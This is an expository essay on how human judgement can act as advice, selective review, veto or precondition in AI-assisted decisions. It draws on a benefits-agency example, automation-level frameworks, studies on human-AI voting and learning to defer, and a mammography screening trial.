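# Advisory, auxiliary and veto roles of human judgement in AI-assisted decisions

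## Four roles for human judgement

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system proposes an action, and a person or institution, the reviewer, has some say in whether it takes effect. Public agencies use such systems to check who qualifies for benefits, hospitals to read scans, and banks to grant credit. A reviewer in an advisory role only offers an opinion, and one in an auxiliary role sees only some of the cases. In a veto role, the reviewer can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, while in a precondition role, the action needs the reviewer's approval. The phrase "human oversight" can cover all four roles, although they lead to very different results when the reviewer is unavailable.

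### From prediction to execution

For example, a benefits agency might use a system that compares the income a claimant has declared with the income her employer has reported. The system first estimates the chance that she earns too much to qualify, which is prediction. It then ranks the agency's options (stop her payments, reduce them, or write to her for documents) against the agency's targets, which is optimisation. The top option, in this case stopping the payments, becomes its recommendation. A person or a piece of software then selects an option, which is a decision in the narrow sense. If the choice is to stop the payments, the agency leaves her out of the payment run on the payment date. This is execution, the step at which the action takes effect.

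Judgement concerns whether the agency should stop this woman's payment at all, which none of these steps addresses directly. *LERA* (Liu, 2026), which proposes making judgement a compulsory condition of automated action, defines a decision as a choice among alternatives within a space of solutions that somebody has already fixed. It defines judgement as concerning whether execution is legitimate and permissible in the circumstances. A caseworker might accept that the prediction is right and that stopping the payment is the cheapest lawful option, but still think the agency should not do it to someone who left hospital last week.

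The distinction is less sharp than Liu suggests. If "do nothing" is one of the options, whoever chooses among them also decides whether to act, and a well-specified optimiser could give weight to the hospital stay. A difference in authority remains, however, because an agency can let software find the best option and still reserve for a person the decision whether to act.

Engineers have separated the steps for a more practical reason, so that a designer can automate one and leave another alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) lists the functions as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. The agency could fully automate sifting records and leave stopping payments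 entirely to staff.

### Four questions that identify a role

A rule may require people to consult the reviewer every time before an action takes effect. In other cases, whether they consult the reviewer depends on a threshold, a random sample, a complaint or somebody's goodwill.

Human judgement may be required without being binding. For example, an official may have a duty to consult a medical adviser but no duty to follow her advice. A judgement can also be binding only as a veto, so that a "no" stops the action but the action can start without approval.

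A reviewer who can change a proposal has more influence than one who can only accept or reject it. If the proposal is to stop a claimant's benefit because of an overpayment, a caseworker who can amend it can reduce the benefit instead. One who cannot may approve a measure she thinks too harsh, because rejecting it would mean ignoring a real overpayment. The power to amend does not determine which role she holds, since both vetoes and approvals can exist with or without it, but it does affect how far her judgement can shape the outcome for the claimant.

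The roles also differ in what happens when nobody responds, which is common in any office because of backlogs, holidays or alerts that never arrive. In Liu's terms, a default-execute action goes ahead unless someone interrupts it, while a default-block action cannot go ahead until someone has given the required judgement. Only this difference separates a veto from a precondition, since a "no" is final in both.

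| Role | Must anyone ask the reviewer? | Does the answer bind? | Can the reviewer change the proposal? | What happens on silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Sometimes, where a rule requires consultation | No | She can suggest changes, which nobody has to adopt | The decision-maker carries on without her view |
| Auxiliary | Only in cases that a rule, a sample or a complaint picks out | Depends on the power she has over those cases | Often, where she takes the case over | All other cases go ahead; the selected ones wait or proceed, depending on the design |
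| Veto | She must receive notice and time to object | A "no" binds; the action needs no "yes" | Usually she can only stop it | The action goes ahead (default-execute) |
| Precondition | Yes, in every case | Yes: without approval there is no action | Depends on the design | Nothing happens (default-block) |

The auxiliary row is less definite than the others because that role concerns which cases a reviewer sees, while the others concern what her answer can do. A reviewer can have both kinds of role at once. If an agency sends a tenth of its cases to a caseworker and holds each of them until she approves, her role is auxiliary across the whole caseload and a precondition within that tenth. Liu uses "auxiliary" more loosely, for any judgement that a system can carry on without, which would include advice and vetoes. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates vetoes, which can stop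 an action, from advice, which cannot.

A precondition also needs a technical or legal mechanism to enforce it, usually called a gate, which holds the action back until someone has recorded an approval. For example, the payment software might reject any stop order that lacks a caseworker's code, or the law might treat an unsigned stop order as void.

### The benefits agency under each role

Suppose the agency gives its caseworker an advisory role. She reads the claimant's file and notes that the extra income was a one-off back payment from an employer. Her note goes into the system as another input, or to a manager who approves stop orders in batches, and in either case it may not change the decision. The process continues even if she writes nothing.

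When human judgement has an auxiliary role, the software stops payments by itself in the cases it treats as clear and passes the rest to the caseworker. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of an automated welfare system that should alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income, or when a claimant is in hardship that no document shows. By that standard, this claimant's file would reach the caseworker. If the software treated a claimant's file as clear, no human would review it unless she appealed, probably after the money had stopped. The EDPS also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if nobody has built in a way for it to defer.

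In the veto role, the caseworker receives a list on Monday of people whose payments will stop unless she strikes out their names by noon on Friday. If she has flu that week and doesn't review the list, everyone on it loses their payment.

Under a precondition role, she may see the same list, but a person's payments stop only if she approves the stop. If she is off sick, everyone on the list keeps being paid, including people who are not entitled to the money.

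Default-block protects the claimant in this example because the proposed action is to stop a payment. If the system instead proposed to renew each claim for another year, and every renewal needed the caseworker's approval, her week in bed would leave claimants without payments. Whether blocking is the cautious choice therefore depends on what the agency counts as an action and what it counts as leaving things alone.

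### What "advisory" usually describes

In ordinary use, "advisory" describes the machine. The EDPS describes decision-support systems as providing recommendations without making the final decision. When a person must make that decision, her judgement is a precondition of the action, and the AI only advises. This arrangement is commonly called AI-as-advisor, an accurate description of the AI's role that is easy to misread as describing the human's.

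In aviation, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of a likely mid-air collision and issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb. Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. As Inagaki described it in 2003, the system could not start the manoeuvre itself, so the pilot's judgement was a precondition for acting on the computer's advice.

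People with formal authority over a decision do not always use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley class overreliance on automation as "misuse", and say it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. According to the EDPS, if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if the rules assign the decision to a person. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". Rubber-stamping is a related practice in which a reviewer approves an output without examining it.

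The EDPS illustrates the danger with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Cases in which an AI system is wrong are better evidence. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS also cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists made the readings themselves, but their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were incorrect.

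### The scale of 1978

The best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order is the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. The levels range from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and that they did not intend the levels as design guidance.

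The original table ran to three pages, and most later authors reproduce a condensed list of ten lines. In Inagaki's version, taken from a 1992 book by Sheridan, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Level 5 thus gives the human a precondition role and level 6 a veto role. If the human does not respond, the computer does not execute the suggestion at level 5, but at level 6 it does so once the time runs out.

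The condensed list also dropped the assurance that the human would have enough time to use the veto. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes level 6 of the original table, where the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list allows a restricted time, which may be too short to check the decision. A caseworker can check forty names in four days, but in ten minutes she can do little more than scroll through them.

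The other levels fit the four roles less neatly. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or a single suggestion and the human has to act on it, so the human's judgement is again a precondition. (Inagaki places the collision-avoidance advice at level 4.) At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and then informs the human always, on request, or only if it decides to, so the human can exercise judgement only afterwards. No level gives humans an advisory role, in which the computer consults a person and then decides for itself. Escalation is missing too, because Sheridan and Verplank's title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out, whereas an agency that escalates hard cases sends different claimants down different routes.

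Johnson and colleagues make the more basic objection that the levels do not form an ordered scale. The scheme mixes selecting, approving and starting an action, which are different kinds of contribution, and more of one is not obviously less of another. They also note that the scheme lists no function for stopping an action, although level 6 seems to require one. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single dimension at all. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. The benefits agency could do so by automating its whole investigation and still holding every stop order for approval. Someone at the agency would have to change that approval from a precondition into a veto, since better software would not do so by itself.

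### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" have largely replaced the numbered levels in current discussion. They have fairly firm meanings in debates about autonomous weapons. A human in the loop must trigger the weapon's action, so their judgement is a precondition. A human on the loop has a veto, because the weapon can act by itself while they watch and may abort.

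Elsewhere "in the loop" has a much looser meaning. In machine learning it often refers to people who help to build a model, for example by labelling data, long before the model is used in any decision. Applied to a finished system, it may mean only that a person takes part somewhere. Liu claims that most human-in-the-loop implementations can still execute a decision when no human has given a judgement. Liu supports "most" only by citing a single book from 1992 and gives no count of actual systems, so the frequency is uncertain. Whatever the frequency, a person can take part in a process without being able to hold it up.

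Careful official definitions can leave the same gap. The EDPS defines human oversight as having at least one operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The caseworker with a Friday deadline and the caseworker whose approval the payment software waits for both meet that definition. Two agencies could therefore both say truthfully that they keep a human in the loop, even though in the week of the flu one would stop every payment on its list and the other would stop none.

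"On the loop" suggests that the action proceeds by default, but it does not specify how long the person has to object or whether the system checks that anyone is watching. A lack of objection could therefore mean that the person agreed or that nobody was watching. Poland's public employment services had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers supervised the algorithm and had authority to override a classification, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. When an adviser did not intervene, the algorithm's category stood, whether she agreed with it or had no time to review it.

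## The advisory role: human judgement as one input among many

In the advisory role, a person's judgement counts towards a decision without settling it. The main argument for this role is that combining several judgements may lead to more accurate decisions than letting one person have the last word. The strength of this argument depends partly on how the person's view is factored into the decision.

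### How a human view becomes an input

An agency can average a person's judgement with the software's estimate, giving each a weight. Suppose a benefits agency's software puts the chance that a claimant earns too much at 90 per cent, while the caseworker, who has read the file, puts it at 10 per cent. If her judgement has a weight of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 90, or 70 per cent. The agency would then stop the payments despite her view if its threshold were 60 per cent, but not if it were 80 per cent. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) models human influence as a weight between 0 and 1, which can vary with how accurate the person and the algorithm are on the case. The ideal rule would give all the weight to whichever is more accurate, though the paper acknowledges that people probably do not use algorithmic advice that way.

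For yes-or-no questions, the agency can hold a vote. A vote is stronger than ordinary advice because the rules guarantee that it counts, but a single voter can still be outvoted.

The agency can also record the caseworker's rating of each claimant as one more field in the file and train a model on past cases to learn how much the rating should count. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that most methods of combining independent human and AI judgements need complex weights and a lot of training data. A learned weight also reflects how useful such ratings usually were. If they rarely added anything to the income records, the model will give a rating almost no weight, even in a case where it matters.

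### Why the last word might cost accuracy

If three caseworkers each judge 70 per cent of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right in 78.4 per cent of cases (all three are right in 34.3 per cent, and exactly two in 44.1 per cent). This gain requires that each voter does better than chance and that their errors are not strongly correlated, conditions that go back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If all three misread the same confusing payslip, a majority vote will not correct the mistake.

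Suppose instead that one of the three hears her colleagues' answers and then decides alone. If she always keeps to her own view, she is right 70 per cent of the time. If she adopts her colleagues' answer whenever both disagree with her, she is right 78.4 per cent of the time, the same as the vote. To do better, she would have to recognise when both colleagues are wrong. The accuracy argument rests on the claim that people are poor at this, so when they have the final say, they overrule good advice too often or bad advice too seldom.

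Doubts about expert discretion are older than current AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl reported a tally of 136 studies, no more than 5 per cent of which favoured the clinicians. Those studies compared judgement with formulas, so they do not show how best to combine the two.

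### A vote compared with the last word

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, April 2026) reports a more direct test. It compares AI-as-advisor, where a person has the last word, with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, where a person and an AI system each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they differ, a second person breaks the tie.

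For a yes-or-no question, the tree amounts to a vote of three that ends as soon as two votes match. The AI and a colleague can outvote the first person, so her judgement is one input among several. The AI's answer still cannot win unless at least one person agrees with it.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists had assessed skin lesions, and endoscopists had classified growths in colonoscopy videos. Other participants had judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers took answers that people had given without AI advice, paired them in every possible order, and calculated how often the tree would have reached the correct answer. They then compared this rate with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

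The tree did better on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. In four of the datasets, however, the interval for the difference includes zero, and for beer reviews the gain was probably too small to matter.

The extra accuracy also requires more human work. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20 per cent of cases with expert endoscopists and in 49 per cent when participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. AI-as-advisor uses one person per case, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the additional work. The study does not include a comparison with an advised person who could also ask a colleague, which would help to separate the effect of the extra work from that of the tree itself.

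### When the person and the AI disagree

The two arrangements differ mainly in the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. The pooled results for those cases show both the appeal and the drawback of voting.

| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Person with the last word ends up right | Tie-breaker ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
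| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People with the last word mostly kept to their first answer. They adopted correct AI advice in 34 per cent of the cases where they needed it, while tie-breakers sided with the correct AI in 71 per cent. Keeping to their first answer helped when the AI was wrong. They rejected its advice in 80 per cent of those cases, compared with 47 per cent for tie-breakers.

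In 100 cases, then, the tree would gain about eight correct answers where the AI was right and lose about four where it was wrong. Voting does better on average because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, but a person with the last word catches more of the AI's errors. On these figures, an agency would do better to give a person the last word if missing an AI error did more than about twice the harm of missing correct advice. That could easily be true in the benefits agency if the errors cut off someone's only income.

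A formula makes the comparison clearer. Let *h* be the share of cases that people get right on their own, and *m* the share that the AI gets right. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is:

hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. For a person with the last word, accuracy is:

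hm + h(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − h)ma

Here *a* is how often someone who was wrong adopts correct advice, and *f* is how often someone who was right adopts incorrect advice. The formula assumes that people do not change their minds when the AI's answer matches theirs.

If people are right 70 per cent of the time and an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6 per cent. When the person makes the final decision, the observed rates of 34 per cent for *a* and 20 per cent for *f* give an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or 75.4 per cent.

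This overstates the gain because people's errors are not independent of the AI's. If they were, a tie-breaker who is right 70 per cent of the time would reject 70 per cent of the AI's errors. In the data, tie-breakers rejected only 47 per cent, since people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. With the observed tie-break rates, the tree's accuracy falls to 79.6 per cent, which is still about four points better than the person with the last word but slightly worse than the AI alone.

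An argument for human advice based only on accuracy can therefore justify removing that advice. If the AI is clearly more accurate, the best number of human votes may be zero. In the ten datasets, the tree sometimes beat the AI alone and sometimes only narrowed the gap. According to the February paper by Berger and colleagues, a combination can generally beat both the AI and a majority of three people only if the people and the AI are similarly accurate and their errors don't overlap too much.

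### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain why the human's last word is weak. The theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, written d′, from a general readiness to accept advice. A d′ of zero means that someone accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The pooled acceptance rates, 34 per cent for right advice and 20 per cent for wrong advice, give a d′ of only about 0.43. They also indicate a general reluctance to take advice, which leads to errors when the AI is usually right.

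More explanation does not reliably fix either problem. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI's advice came with an explanation. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The last three all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. A tie-breaker who does barely better than chance is a poor check on such an AI, and people would have done better by deferring to it.

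In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the tree beat AI-as-advisor by 8 points for the weakest third of participants and 1.9 points for the strongest. But when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, participants did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice. A hospital that adopted the tree would therefore have reason to reserve tie-breaks for senior doctors.

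No hospital or agency used the tree in this study. The researchers broke ties by reusing participants' unaided answers, so those participants did not know that another person and an AI had disagreed. In a real office, the second caseworker might guess that she had been given a case because of a disagreement, or learn which answer came from a senior colleague. Either could make her judgement less independent, and the result depends on that independence.

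The 80 per cent rejection rate for wrong advice also varies with circumstances. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the mammography experiment the EDPS cites, incorrect suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The contrast may be partly due to timing. In several of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and someone who already has an opinion may be harder to mislead. If so, giving a person the final decision protects against AI errors mainly when that person forms a judgement before seeing the recommendation.

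### Evidence from many experiments

The reanalysis fits a wider body of research, most of which addresses a slightly different question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the loss mostly concerns systems of that kind.

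The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If that is right, giving people the final decision reduces accuracy only in some jobs, and an agency would need to compare its caseworkers' accuracy with its software's to find out which kind of job it has.

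The same pattern appears with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 release includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again performed better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations again performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in individual entries are likely. The similarity to the earlier result is still notable because the two analyses share almost no studies.

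In the newer meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. It suggests dividing the task as an alternative to giving the human a vote or the last word. The benefits agency could let software match the income records and ask the caseworker only about things she is better placed to know, such as whether a payment was a one-off. Neither meta-analysis compares a human last word with a vote, so the evidence on that question comes mainly from Berger and colleagues.

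### The broken leg

Meehl, whose work did much to promote formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule one. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, however good its record, because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for the formula to include.

All three forms of input handle such a fact badly. In the benefits example, a caseworker who is certain that the extra income was a one-off back payment can lower her own estimate to zero, but with a weight of 0.25 the combined figure falls only from 70 to 67.5 per cent. A trained model may have been trained on too few such cases to give her rating the full weight it deserves here. In the confirmation tree, her colleague, who does not know about the back payment, may break the tie the wrong way. Keeping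 the two apart protects the vote from shared errors, but it also prevents the caseworker from telling her colleague about the payment.

This does not mean the caseworker should have the last word on everything. People may also see exceptions where there are none, and a rule that lets them override the formula whenever they feel sure will let through their mistakes as well as their insights. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found people rely too much on algorithms when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less so. The agency could instead let her add the fact to the file, check it with the employer, and run the assessment again. This would preserve the advisory role, but only if the agency has provided a place to record the fact and somebody acts on it.

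A case similar to the broken leg occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a history. The workers could still hear the call and look up the correct records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they responded to the faulty scores, using data from 11,802 reports.

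Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. Of the investigated reports in this range, social workers later opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15 per cent of the others. The workers had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

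Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. For the highest-risk group, the county required a supervisor's approval to drop a report, so overriding the tool took more effort than following it. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled highest-risk, and were less likely to investigate those given the label in error, but still investigated 57 per cent of them. The researchers found no comparable correction of overestimates below the highest range of scores.

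The study is good evidence that officials can use facts a model lacks in real cases with real consequences. It is weaker evidence for giving humans the final say in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not compare this arrangement with others, and most of the displayed scores were correct or close to correct. The workers had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and the researchers question whether later recruits would do as well. No one tested whether a vote among several workers, all with access to the records, would have caught more of the errors.

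### Advice that nobody has to take

Correct advice may change nothing, because the person who receives it can ignore it without facing consequences. A manager at the benefits agency who does not read the caseworker's note does not have to explain why, and may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant complains.

The accuracy results for voting do not apply to this kind of advice. The confirmation tree counts every vote, including inconvenient ones, whereas ordinary advice has only the weight its recipient gives it, which may be least when she is most attached to the proposal. An agency can make advice harder to ignore, for example by requiring the manager to record her reasons whenever she departs from the caseworker's view. If she always follows the advice, it has the same effect as a binding power, but the caseworker cannot rely on her doing so. Advisory boards face the same difficulty.

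The problem is worse when the advice concerns whether to act at all. Berger and colleagues could score every answer because each case had a correct one. A laboratory had examined the growth from the colonoscopy, and the video was either a deepfake or genuine. A manager who ignores advice on such questions may eventually see the effect in her error rate. But if the caseworker advises against stopping payments to a woman who left hospital last week, even though the income figures are correct, no later test result will show that the manager should have listened.

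## The auxiliary role: escalation, spot checks and appeals

A reviewer in an auxiliary role judges only some of the cases, so the way cases reach her matters a great deal. At the benefits agency, the software can refer a claimant's file to the caseworker, a manager can pick it for checking, or the claimant can complain. The main argument for limiting the caseworker to these files is that she doesn't have time to examine every claimant's file properly. Serious mistakes in the files she never sees are the main worry.

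### Three routes to the reviewer

In escalation, the software starts the review. It assesses every file and estimates how likely its answer is to be wrong, or how much harm a mistake would do. If the estimate passes the agency's limit, the file goes to the caseworker. The claimant is usually still receiving her money at this point, because the agency doesn't stop payments before the caseworker answers.

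In a spot check, a manager or an outside auditor reviews a sample of the files that the software handled alone. A random check gives every file the same chance of selection, while a targeted check focuses on a group someone already suspects, such as claimants with irregular hours. The manager can hold the sampled files until she has checked them, or she may be reviewing payments that stopped months ago.

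The claimant has to start an appeal herself, after the agency has acted. By then her payments have stopped, and the agency may already be recovering money from her. She has to notice the decision, suspect that it is wrong, find out where to complain and collect her payslips, possibly while she is behind with the rent.

### When the software should hand over a case

The basic rule for escalation compares two expected costs. The software should hand over a case when the expected cost of its own error is greater than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's error. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong, *q* the chance that the caseworker would be wrong, *L* the harm from an error and *c* the cost of a review. The software should then hand over the case if:

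pL > c + qL, or equivalently p − q > c/L

Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does £1,000 of harm, a review costs £30, and the caseworker gets 2 per cent of such cases wrong. Referring a case then has an expected cost of £50, made up of £30 for the review and £20 for the caseworker's possible error. If the software has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, acting alone has an expected cost of £60, so it should refer the case. The break-even point is 5 per cent, and below that the software should act alone.

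If the caseworker gets 10 per cent of some type of case wrong, perhaps because the claimants are self-employed and their accounts are confusing, the break-even point for that type rises to 13 per cent. So a file can be hard for the software and still not be worth referring to the caseworker.

The result also depends on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only the £200 it spends correcting a wrongful stop, and not the claimant's missed rent, the original break-even point rises from 5 to 17 per cent. The software would then keep many files that it should refer if the agency counted the claimant's losses too.

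### Training a model to defer

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. It applies the same penalty to every referral, whoever receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", which takes the next decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty.

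To train such a model, Madras and colleagues score the whole system, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. The model can therefore learn to pass on cases where the person is likely to do better, and to pass on fewer cases from a group the person is biased against. Deferral improved accuracy or fairness in their experiments, but they simulated the human decision-makers, so the results do not show how real officials would respond.

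*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty. The system should defer when the expert's answer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Adding a penalty for asking gives the rule in the benefits example.

The system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. Training requires past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and during training rewards it whenever the expert was right.

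An agency could instead train the classifier separately, estimate how often the caseworker is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail when the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of case. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A classifier that has to learn both groups does badly on each, while one trained together with the rejector can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. At the benefits agency, the software could specialise in salaried claimants if caseworkers were reliable about casual workers, but it would then handle casual workers' claims poorly when those caseworkers were away.

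Later work models human reviewers more realistically. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the extension from one expert to several. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports an image-recognition experiment with three groups of human labellers, whose strengths the researchers had artificially altered. The algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable groups. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts whose performance changes over time.

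*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a limit on experts' capacity, so the decision to refer a case depends partly on how busy they are. This makes sense for the office, since another file in a long queue delays everyone behind it. But it also means that a claimant's chance of human review can depend on how many other files are waiting that week.

### Errors made with confidence

The software decides which cases to hand over by estimating how likely it is to be wrong. If it is wrong about a case but puts the chance of error at 1 per cent, the caseworker never receives it. Suppose the software proposes stopping payments to 10,000 people and refers 1,000 of these cases to caseworkers, of which 200 are wrong. It acts alone on the other 9,000, of which 90 are wrong. Even if the caseworkers correct every mistake they see, 90 people wrongly lose their payments.

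The problem can grow without anyone in the office noticing. If employers change how they report pay, the software might start making mistakes in 5 per cent of the cases it classes as clear, without its confidence scores falling. Wrongful stops would rise to 450, but the caseworkers' pile would look much the same.

Rare facts are especially likely to cause such errors. Madras and colleagues cite work by Attenberg and colleagues on how hard it is for a model to learn which cases it is likely to get wrong, particularly rare ones. In Meehl's example, the formula contains nothing about broken legs, so its confidence does not fall when a man breaks his leg.

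Feedback from reviewers may not solve the problem either. In the system *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes, reviewers give feedback only on the cases the system refers to them. Their feedback can show that a referral was unnecessary, but it provides no direct evidence about errors in the cases the system kept.

Learning to defer also doesn't identify cases where the software has the facts right but the agency should not act, as with the claimant who had just left hospital. The model trains on cases with a known correct answer, and there may not be one for whether the agency should act.

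One partial remedy is to refer cases to a person based on what could go wrong, however confident the software is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" for AI agents, systems that can carry out actions by themselves. Fixed rules block some actions, allow some low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The rules take account of whether the action can be undone and how much damage it might do. An agency could use the same approach to refer every payment stop that would leave a household with no income. But someone still has to classify the actions, and a dangerous one that ends up on the "allow" list will bypass the reviewer.

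### Triage in breast-cancer screening

Many breast-cancer screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this means reading hundreds of images a week, most with no signs of cancer, at a time when programmes are short of radiologists. MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether AI could select the mammograms that needed escalation to a second reader.

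*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted possible signs of cancer for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

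The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

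| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The panel also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial tested whether the interval-cancer rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group met this criterion. Since the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

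These results strongly support using AI to direct scarce human attention, but not removing people from the easy cases. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist read it. The radiologists also saw the software's highlights, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of triage from the benefit of the highlights.

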